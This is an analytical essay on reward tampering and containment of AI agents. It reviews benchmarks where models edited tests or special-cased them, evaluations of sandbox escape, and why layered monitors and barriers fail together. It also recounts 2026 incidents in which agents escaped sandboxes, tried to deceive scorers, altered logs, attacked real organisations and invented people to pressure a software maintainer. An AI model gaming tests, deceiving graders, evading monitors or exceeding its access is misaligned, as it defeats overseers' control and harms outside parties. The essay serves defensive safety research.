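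Some models edited the tests, which corresponds to tampering because the tests determine the score. Others came closer to gaming by leaving the test files alone and writing programs that fitted the tests instead of the instructions, for instance by treating the tested cases as exceptions. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

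Zhong and colleagues restricted access to the tests in two ways. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented edits from affecting the score, but some models still passed by cheating in other ways. This restriction worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests.

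The models may already have been using the remaining cheating methods before the ban, rather than switching to them because of it. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four methods, and GPT-5 and o3 each used every method in more than 14% of their cheats. The three methods other than editing the tests therefore made up more than 42% of each model's cheats before any restriction. Even if neither model switched methods, a ban on edits would have removed less than 58% of its cheating. Measuring substitution would require counting how often each model used the other methods before and after the ban.

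In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas agents in Thaman's benchmark cheated more when honest work took more steps. These findings are compatible. Honest work on an impossible task never passes, however easy the original task was, so a harder original doesn't reduce the reward for honest work. But it can make cheating harder, because an agent may have to understand more of the software before it can find a shortcut.

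Designers might use a monitor to close the routes that a read-only file leaves open. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in records of completed runs. The models caught 86–89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. Some of the cheats they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. A monitor like this could leave an agent with the methods that are hardest to recognize.

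### Two routes and four access regimes

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested protections against two routes to tampering, separately and together. Their agents edited code that trains a small machine learning model and were scored on that model's performance on test data kept out of training. An agent could cheat by changing the code that calculates the score (the evaluator) or by letting the training code read the test data.

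The researchers first used a scripted attacker, a program that carries out fixed attacks on both routes. The table shows how often each attack succeeded under four access regimes. The results were identical for the two language models in the study, with 120 episodes per model in each regime.

| Access regime | Changing the evaluator | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
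| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each protection closed one route and left the other fully open. This shows that designers needed both, but it does not show that closing one route makes an attacker switch to the other, because the script would have attacked both anyway. The 120 failed attacks also do not show that the combined protections would stop a different attack, since every episode used the same attacks.

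Two other types of agent provide better evidence. The researchers asked them to improve the score and did not tell them to cheat. They tried to change the evaluator in half of all episodes but never tried to read the test data, even when the evaluator was locked. There was therefore no sign that they substituted one route for the other.

This is weak evidence about current agents. The language models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Both are far less capable than the leading models of 2026 and may have failed to find the other route. Atinafu and Cohen also excluded operating-system-level escapes, and they acknowledge that their file-access log can miss some reads.

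Atinafu and Cohen report an attempt rate of 0.5 for both models. Each model had 240 episodes in each regime, 120 from each of two types of agent. If each episode had an independent 50% chance of an attempt, exactly 120 attempts would occur only about 5% of the time. One agent type may have changed the evaluator in every episode while the other never did. The rate would then depend on the mix of agents, which the researchers chose to make equal. But they do not break the figure down by agent type, and they describe it as approximate in the abstract, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

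Their definition of an attempt includes any proposed change to the main evaluation file, whatever its purpose. A weak model that rewrites most of the files it sees would count as attempting to tamper, even if it had not identified the change as a way to raise its score.

### Did locking reduce attempts?

When Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator, successful tampering fell from half of episodes to zero. Agents could still edit the evaluator in their workspace, but the researchers calculated the score with an untouched copy stored elsewhere, so the edits no longer affected it. Atinafu and Cohen write in the abstract that locking eliminated tampering attempts, but their results do not show that the agents made fewer edits.

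The read-only condition in ImpossibleBench worked similarly, because Zhong and colleagues reversed any changes to the tests before scoring. Both experiments are therefore better evidence about moving the score calculation out of the agent's reach than about refusing the agent's edits.

The difference matters for an agent that compares the returns from tampering and the task. In the terms used earlier, it tampers if sB + (1 − s)F − c > V. Refusing edits only lowers s, the chance of success, which a more capable agent may raise again. If the designers calculate the score elsewhere, a successful edit earns no more than a failed one. B then equals F, and the condition becomes

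F − c > V

The chance of success no longer affects whether tampering is worthwhile. If a failed attempt earns no more reward than honest work, tampering by this route can't earn more either, even for an agent that succeeds every time. The agent also gets no extra reward for its edits during training, so it has no reason to learn to repeat them.

The protection fails if the agent can reach the separate copy or change the information it receives. The agent can also still gain as much reward as before by other routes. If it lets its training code read the test data, for example, the evaluator will report a higher score even though the agent hasn't altered it. An agent that plans ahead may also predict that its edits will have no effect and search for a method that works.

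A refusal may lead an agent to try another route sooner, because the agent learns at once that the first is closed. An agent whose edits appear to succeed but have no effect has less reason to look elsewhere until it sees its score. Neither experiment compared these two cases. Researchers could do so by testing the same agents under both conditions and counting their attempts on every route.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25–31% for the agents that tried to improve the score. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this to extra checks and to the agents running the evaluation more often. Blocking the test data alone added little running time. Using both protections added only about 2% for a control agent that made no edits.

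### Giving the agent another option

Designers can also make substitution less likely without closing any route, by making it easier for the agent to stop. In one condition of ImpossibleBench, a model could still cheat in all the same ways, but it could also report a fault in the task and hand the task over to a human, which immediately ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

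These are relative reductions of 83% and 76%, more than a ban on edits could achieve for either model if its mix of methods were the same. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, although making the tests read-only worked well for that model. Designers therefore cannot assume that the best measure for one model will be the best for another.

The option may work because an agent facing an impossible task can't pass honestly, so without the option it has to keep submitting programs that fail or cheat. Feedback on failed submissions also increases cheating. Across the models, allowing several submissions raised the honest pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

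Stricter instructions also helped, though their effect varied greatly. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass the tests without changing them, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the stricter instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

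### Sandboxes with a deliberate weakness

Anthropic has since tested similar measures on agents that can leave a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the agent finish. The evaluation shows what agents do when they meet an obstacle and an unauthorized route is open. It does not test reward tampering, because the agent leaves the sandbox to complete its task and does not change how it is scored.

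Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. The researchers chose weaknesses that were easy to find, so that the results would depend more on the agent's willingness to leave than on its skill. Some tasks could not be finished inside the sandbox. The instructions urged the agent to search thoroughly or stressed that the work was urgent, but never gave it permission to leave. A second sandbox surrounded the first to prevent real harm.

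The four newest models accessed, tried to access or looked at something outside the boundary in 21–32% of scenarios. In only 0.6–1.6% of scenarios did they misuse what they found, meaning they used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The misuse rate was 12.7% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Treating every crossing as misuse would greatly exaggerate the newer models' misconduct, but the misuse rate alone leaves out most of their crossings.

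O'Rahilly and Kaviani then described the sandbox in the agent's instructions and added six rules, including one to stop and report when it lacked access it needed. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, this reduced the number of times models reached outside the sandbox by 68–96%. The newest models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 did so in almost a quarter. In a separate test, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7–33 percentage points. Like the option to hand over a task in ImpossibleBench, the tool gave the agent a legitimate way to respond to the problem it had found.

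The researchers also combined the rules and reporting tools with a filter that checks each command before it runs. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports no misuse by five of the six models and misuse in 0.1% of scenarios by Mythos 5. Two models completed about 9% fewer tasks under the combined measures. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since an agent that obeys the rules cannot finish a task that requires leaving the sandbox.

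These rates do not estimate how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt agents to leave and left out the safeguards its products have. The agents also often suspected a test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios, and the four newest models did so more often than the two older ones. The researchers could not determine whether suspicion made the newer models more cautious or whether training produced both. If suspicion was the cause, the same models may be less cautious in real work.

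Instructions and reporting tools do not close a route, so Anthropic also recommends technical limits on access. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cites the company's documentation for managed agents, which warns that a blocked agent may try another path. The documentation advises customers to allow connections only to the destinations an agent needs. It also notes that permission to connect to a destination covers everything the agent can do there, not only the operation the customer intended.

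## Why several protections may fail together

Designers often combine protections, as Anthropic did when it gave its agents rules, reporting tools and a command filter. If two protections A and B fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely, then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Defense in depth is much more effective when protections fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time, with harm occurring only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply and the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If all ten always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, so nine of the protections add nothing.

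When failures are correlated, the last term has to change:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

This version always holds, but it requires designers to know how B performs in exactly the circumstances that defeat A.

### Conditions that defeat several techniques

Dung and Mai looked for circumstances in which several protections might fail together by comparing seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to share their developers' goals, AI systems that collude, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. Another is that training may generalize dangerously, so that a model behaves well only in situations like those it trained on.

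Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three share almost all their failure conditions, so a developer who uses all of them may get little more protection than from using one.

Two other techniques avoid most of those conditions but require developers to give up much more. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. Its main weakness is that developers may not accept a less capable system.

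The most promising combination in the comparison is debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both are vulnerable to dangerous generalization, and it is unclear whether developers can combine them.

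Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They judged each case from the literature and their own reasoning, and did not estimate probabilities. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to a condition and still rarely fail together when it occurs. The comparison covers only training and design, not monitoring or other forms of containment.

### How unknown capability links barriers

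A more capable agent may find several barriers easier to beat, even if those barriers have nothing else in common. In an invented example, designers believe that an agent has a 90% chance of being weak and a 10% chance of being strong. A weak agent beats each of two barriers 2% of the time, and a strong one beats each 82% of the time. For either type of agent, the barriers fail independently.

Each barrier fails on average 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of the time. The product rule suggests that both fail 1% of the time, but the true figure is

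0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676

or about 6.8%. The failure of one barrier is evidence about the agent. Once an agent has beaten one, the chance that it is strong rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that it beats the other is 68%.

Adding more barriers of this type reduces the risk only slowly. With three, the chance that all fail is 5.5%, and with ten it is still 1.4%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the strong agent, which each extra barrier stops only 18% of the time.

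Tests may not reveal that the barriers' failures are correlated. If designers test both barriers on an agent known to be weak, each fails 2% of the time and both fail together 0.04% of the time, exactly as they would if the failures were independent. The correlation appears only across agents of different capability.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works best if programs written independently also fail independently.

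Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

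Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the product rule predicts fewer than 130 from their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on each of two tests.

Some of these failures came from different people making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

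Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from several versions of a program may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, though their experiment covered one small problem. They did not conclude that writing several versions is useless, but they suggested that engineers not use the method in crucial systems, such as those where a failure could endanger lives, until there was more evidence.

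Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide a model that explains such results. Some inputs are difficult for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

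The first term on the right is the product rule's prediction. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so programs written separately fail together more often than the rule predicts. The barrier example works the same way, with the agent's capability in place of the input. The average failure rate is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0576, which gives 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676.

### Making protections different

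Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs written by different methods. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the chance that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures the extent to which the same inputs are difficult for both methods. It can be zero or negative, so deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

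The table applies this to the barrier example. The existing barrier fails 2% of the time against a weak agent and 82% against a strong one, and the designers add one of four other barriers.

| Added barrier | Fails against weak agent | Fails against strong agent | Average failure rate | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the existing one | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Unaffected by capability | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
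| Unaffected by capability, less reliable | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Better against strong agents | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

A barrier that fails twice as often can thus be the better addition, which supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. A barrier that works better against strong agents is harder to imagine, but designers might get a similar effect by testing agents' abilities and giving the most capable ones the fewest permissions. This would fail if a strong agent could appear weak in the tests.

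Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and find clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement about how much. Even identical copies can help against some faults. When a company ran two copies of its software on loosely connected computers, the pair tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only when a computer is in a particular state. This result is less encouraging for containment, because an agent that finds a dependable way past a barrier can use it on an identical copy.

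AI creates new ways for apparently separate protections to resemble each other. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that two organizations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still use the same AI model, or models trained on the same public data. Ghanem also cites two 2026 studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers and found that the agents' programs often failed together.

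### Measuring checks on agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often different checks on an agent's actions fail together. The checks examined a proposed action, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before the agent carried it out. One was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from the same company.

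Yang ran all five checks on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a check should block them. The table compares two pairs of checks and counts referring an action to a human reviewer as catching it.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, by the product rule | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

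To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent checks a combination is worth:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the measured chance that all the checks miss, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two independent checks give n = 2. If the checks are equally reliable and always miss the same actions, n = 1.

On a stricter count, which treats referring an action to a human as a miss, each pair of judges was worth 1.22 to 1.44 independent checks. The rules combined with one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, while all four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

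A check's accuracy poorly predicted how many dangerous actions it would catch that other checks missed. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud-computing actions, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but they caught no more of the actions missed by a three-judge panel than the original rules had. Adding the original rules to a three-judge panel caught an average of 21.5 dangerous actions that the panel had missed, while adding a fourth judge caught 5.5.

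One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those it referred for human review counted as caught, and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is appropriate only where a reviewer is available and can recognize the danger.

These results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge in the table. Yang's planned statistical test for independence was inconclusive for most pairs and failed for the rest. The rules and the three sets of actions all came from Yang's project, which had added some rules after test actions exposed gaps. On actions from another team, every check missed most of the dangerous ones, and pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

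The more serious limit for reward tampering is that nobody in Yang's study was trying to beat the checks. An agent that learns from reward may find actions that both the rules and the judges miss, even if such actions were rare in Yang's sample. An earlier study that Yang cites did use an adaptive attacker, to test defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of defenses that could be measured. But all those defenses depended on the same model, so the study does not show how well a more varied combination would resist an adaptive attacker.

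### Can a barrier and an incentive design fail together?

A barrier and an incentive design seem likely to fail for different reasons. A barrier fails when an agent can get past it, while an incentive design fails when the agent still has something to gain by tampering. An agent that lacks either the ability or a reason to tamper should do little harm. This is a strong argument for using both protections, but it doesn't justify multiplying their average failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

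An agent has the most reason to look for a way past a barrier when the incentive design has failed, so the barrier may fail much more often then than it does on average. REALab's tampering detector, for example, caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained with it, but an agent that had learned to evade it did so 46% of the time. If an incentive design failed in 10% of cases and this detector were the barrier behind it, the estimated chance of both failing would be zero based on the first agent and 4.6% based on the second.

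The two protections may also rest on the same mistake about what the agent can reach. Designers might use one diagram of the agent's surroundings both to decide where to put barriers and to show that the agent gains nothing by tampering. If that diagram leaves out a connection, both protections could fail.

In the earlier gridworld with the locked gate, the agent could open the way to an extra diamond by flipping the rock parameter, and a wall around the parameter tiles would have stopped it. Now suppose a hidden cable connects the rock tile to the gate, and a switch beside the gate can send a signal back along the cable.

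The cable lets the reward function open the gate, which breaks the privacy assumption and gives the agent a reason to tamper. It also lets the agent flip the parameter from outside the wall, so the agent tampers just as it would if there were no wall. Designers who did not know about the cable would have wrongly believed both that the agent had no reason to tamper and that the wall would stop it if it tried.

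Suppose there is a 5% chance that designers have missed a connection like this, in which case both protections fail. Otherwise, each fails 5% of the time, independently of the other. Each protection then fails 9.75% of the time overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of about 1%, but the true rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2%. Adding more protections based on the same diagram could not reduce it below 5%. Designers would do better to have someone else look for missing connections, or to block all access by default so that the barrier depends less on the diagram.

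Protections may also fail together if the same AI model rates an agent's actions during training and monitors them afterwards. If the model mistakes a form of tampering for good work, it may reward the tampering during training and allow it later. A different model may help, but Yang's results suggest that it could make many of the same mistakes. Ghanem notes that errors in a specification can pass every check that compares a system with that specification. If the designers' written definition of tampering omits something, changing the model that applies the definition won't correct the omission.

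Some incentive designs depend on a barrier. In Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room proposal, a fast enough two-way leak would breach the barrier and also give the agent a reason to seek influence outside the room.

### The cost of another barrier

A new barrier also adds code, equipment and settings, any of which may fail. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall because it adds components, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that complex redundant systems introduce new forms of unreliability.

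A monitor may need access to the agent's reward records to look for tampering. If it can also change those records, an agent that gains control of the monitor has another way to tamper with its reward. A language model used as a monitor must also read the agent's text, which the agent may write to influence the monitor's judgment. Designers can reduce these risks by giving the monitor read-only access and keeping it as simple as possible.

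When barriers tend to fail together, adding one removes less risk, so the faults it introduces can more easily outweigh its benefit. In the capability example, one barrier fails 10% of the time, and adding another with the same weakness reduces the risk to 6.8%. The second barrier is worthwhile only if its own faults add less than 3.2 percentage points of risk. If the barriers failed independently, the limit would be 9 points.

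Keeping protections different can also interfere with other safety measures. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing chose not to use separately written versions of the software on its 777 aircraft. Communication between software and system engineers helps them find errors in the requirements, and keeping the versions independent would have restricted it. Boeing instead ran the software on different types of processor.

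## How partial containment creates false confidence

A barrier can also change how people behave. People have false confidence in a barrier when they trust it to do more than anyone has shown it can. For example, designers might test a sandbox against one generation of agents and then rely on it to contain the next.

Designers can reasonably give an agent more access because a barrier exists. In a hypothetical example, an agent without a barrier has a 10% chance of causing damage worth 100, so the expected damage is 10. The designers add a barrier that they believe reduces the chance to 1%, and let the agent work on systems where the damage would be 500. If they are right, the expected damage falls to 0.01 × 500 = 5, and the agent does more useful work.

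But if the barrier only reduces the chance to 4%, the expected damage rises to 20, twice what it was with no barrier. If the designers had left the agent's access unchanged, the same barrier would have reduced the expected damage to 4. The extra access makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 2%, so the designers need evidence that it is.

### Four mechanisms

Partial containment can lead to false confidence, or make it more harmful, in at least four ways:

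- People give an agent more access, or remove other protections, because a barrier exists.
- A barrier blocks attempts silently, so nobody learns that the agent has a motive to get past it.
- A barrier fails, but nobody notices because other protections still prevent harm.
- People see a warning and do not act on it.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a problem he called the fallacy of defense in depth. When a system has several protections, losing one usually has no visible effect because the others still prevent an accident. People under pressure to save time or money may therefore let several protections lapse without seeing the danger. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere.

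*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure. People who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Each guard may do less because others are also on duty, which he calls social shirking. And a new guard may turn out to be a thief, so an extra protection can itself cause the failure.

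Overcompensation means taking more risks because protections make people feel safer, which here would mean granting an agent more access. Social shirking, where people assume someone else will deal with a problem, is one possible reason for ignoring a warning. Rasmussen and Sagan show how extra protections can backfire, but not how often they do.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in a service the sandbox relied on. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

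*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

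Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. They soon worked out answers that would pass, but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, alter their records or interfere with the grading. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks, but in both accounts they were pursuing a score.

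Much of the agents' effort went into getting past a scorer that apparently did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search the records. They caution that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

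This incident comes closest to reward tampering, because the agents tried to interfere with the process that scored them. The score came from a test and was not used to train the models. However, OpenAI found that the research model had earned reward in earlier training for probing its surroundings and using tools it was not supposed to. This behavior became more common during one training run.

Anthropic's incidents were different, although the Harvard Gazette described both companies' models as breaking out of a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left some test machines connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model reached the internet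 and then broke into a real organization's systems. The six runs affected three organizations.

The models' task was to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape and no sign that the models had goals beyond this task. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognizing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only an internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

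The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had left internet access open on purpose. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

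Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. These runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their assigned task.

| Tests run by | What the agents pursued | State of the barrier | What alerted the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A passing score, partly by deceiving the scorer | In place, but the agents beat it | An internal alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
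| Anthropic | The assigned exercise | Absent, but people believed it was in place | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | The assigned task | Absent by choice | General security monitoring, about three days after the behavior began |

Only OpenAI's incident shows agents defeating an existing barrier, and only that incident clearly involved an attempt to influence a score. Anthropic's incidents are still good examples of false confidence, because people relied on a barrier that did not exist.

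### More access and fewer safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran their tests without some of the safeguards these models normally have. They had a good reason, which was to measure the models' full abilities, but removing safeguards made the tests depend more on containment. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are safe only with appropriate containment, and that checking every path to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. In effect, it removed safeguards without verifying the containment that was supposed to make this safe.

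The missing safeguards may have mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. In preliminary experiments, these additions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safe, so independent tests would be valuable.

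AISI used a sandbox that separated the agents from its own systems. This protected AISI but not anyone on the internet. AISI explains that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same access had become more dangerous because the agents could do more with it.

Better safeguards may also have encouraged Anthropic to give Claude more access in everyday work. But Anthropic says that refusing access means giving up more as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, so it might have granted much of this access even without better safeguards.

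### What a silent barrier hides

On May 8, during training, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could reach only through the internet. The agent tried to get online through the service that agents later exploited, and failed. The barrier worked, but the attempt showed that the agent would try to get past a barrier if its task required it. By May 26, other agents had succeeded. OpenAI does not record anyone noticing such behavior until around the time of that success.

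If a barrier blocks attempts without reporting them, people may take the absence of incidents as evidence that the agent is not trying. Suppose the barrier lets through one attempt in 1,000. After 100 independent attempts, there is still about a 90% chance that none has succeeded, so the agent will usually look the same as one that has never tried.

A barrier that reports what it blocks can also serve as a detector. Suppose an agent keeps trying to get past it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Whenever the barrier blocks an attempt, there is a probability d that someone investigates and stops the agent. Otherwise, the agent tries again. The chance that it gets through before anyone stops it is

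p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table gives some invented cases.

| Attempts that succeed (p) | Blocked attempts that lead someone to stop the agent (d) | Chance that the agent gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 18% |

A barrier that stops 99.9% of an agent's attempts without alerting anyone will eventually fail if the agent can make unlimited attempts. A barrier that stops only 90% but raises an alert each time has an 82% chance of exposing the agent before it gets through, if people act on half of the alerts. A stronger barrier is still better when people act on the same share of alerts. The 82% figure assumes that the agent does not learn from its failures.

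Anthropic has started to use blocked attempts in this way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

That person still has to find out why the agent made the attempt. It may have needed a missing file or been trying to interfere with the scorer. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. An early investigation might have led OpenAI to remove the impossible tasks, which would have given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

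OpenAI's response to an outage in early July shows what can happen when people repair a barrier without addressing the motive for getting past it. The agents' activity had crashed the shared service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the routes they had found. But the agents still had impossible tasks, and the research model had trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. When the tests resumed, agents soon found another route.

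Investigators also need reliable records. Wijk and colleagues examined records and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them, though only in small, obvious experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors used. These claims could both be correct if the graders and monitors use other logs.

If designers use alerts to penalize an agent during training, fewer alerts could mean that the agent has stopped tampering or that it has learned to hide its attempts, as one agent did with REALab's tampering detector.

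### Failures that stay hidden

The OpenAI agents bypassed the block on direct internet access by using the shared service. A test of direct connections could therefore have found the block working while agents were online. OpenAI describes one agent that tried to reach the internet on July 9, was refused, and then found an indirect route. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have had good reason to think containment was working.

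The missing barrier in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for longer. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. The open connection probably caused no visible trouble in most runs because the models could work on the exercise without it. In two of the three incidents, a model turned to the internet after failing to reach its simulated target. The exercise therefore helped hide the missing barrier, as Rasmussen's account would predict.

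The affected organizations did not provide a warning either. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

The instructions may have made the missing barrier more dangerous. The models initially treated real systems as part of the simulation because they had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic suggests that they might have behaved differently if they had been told that they had access. A false statement about a barrier can mislead the agent as well as the people who rely on the barrier.

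GitLab, which makes software development tools, has a sandbox for AI agents. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, the agent continues unprotected. This avoids interrupting the work, but a user who knows only that the sandbox is enabled may think it protects every run.

Suppose that such a sandbox stops 99.9% of attempts when it runs but fails to start 2% of the time, and that every attempt succeeds without it. These figures are invented. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds is

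0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the rate that a test of the running sandbox would suggest. Almost all the risk comes from the runs in which it never started. Designers could avoid this by making the agent stop whenever its sandbox is unavailable, or at least by counting the unprotected runs.

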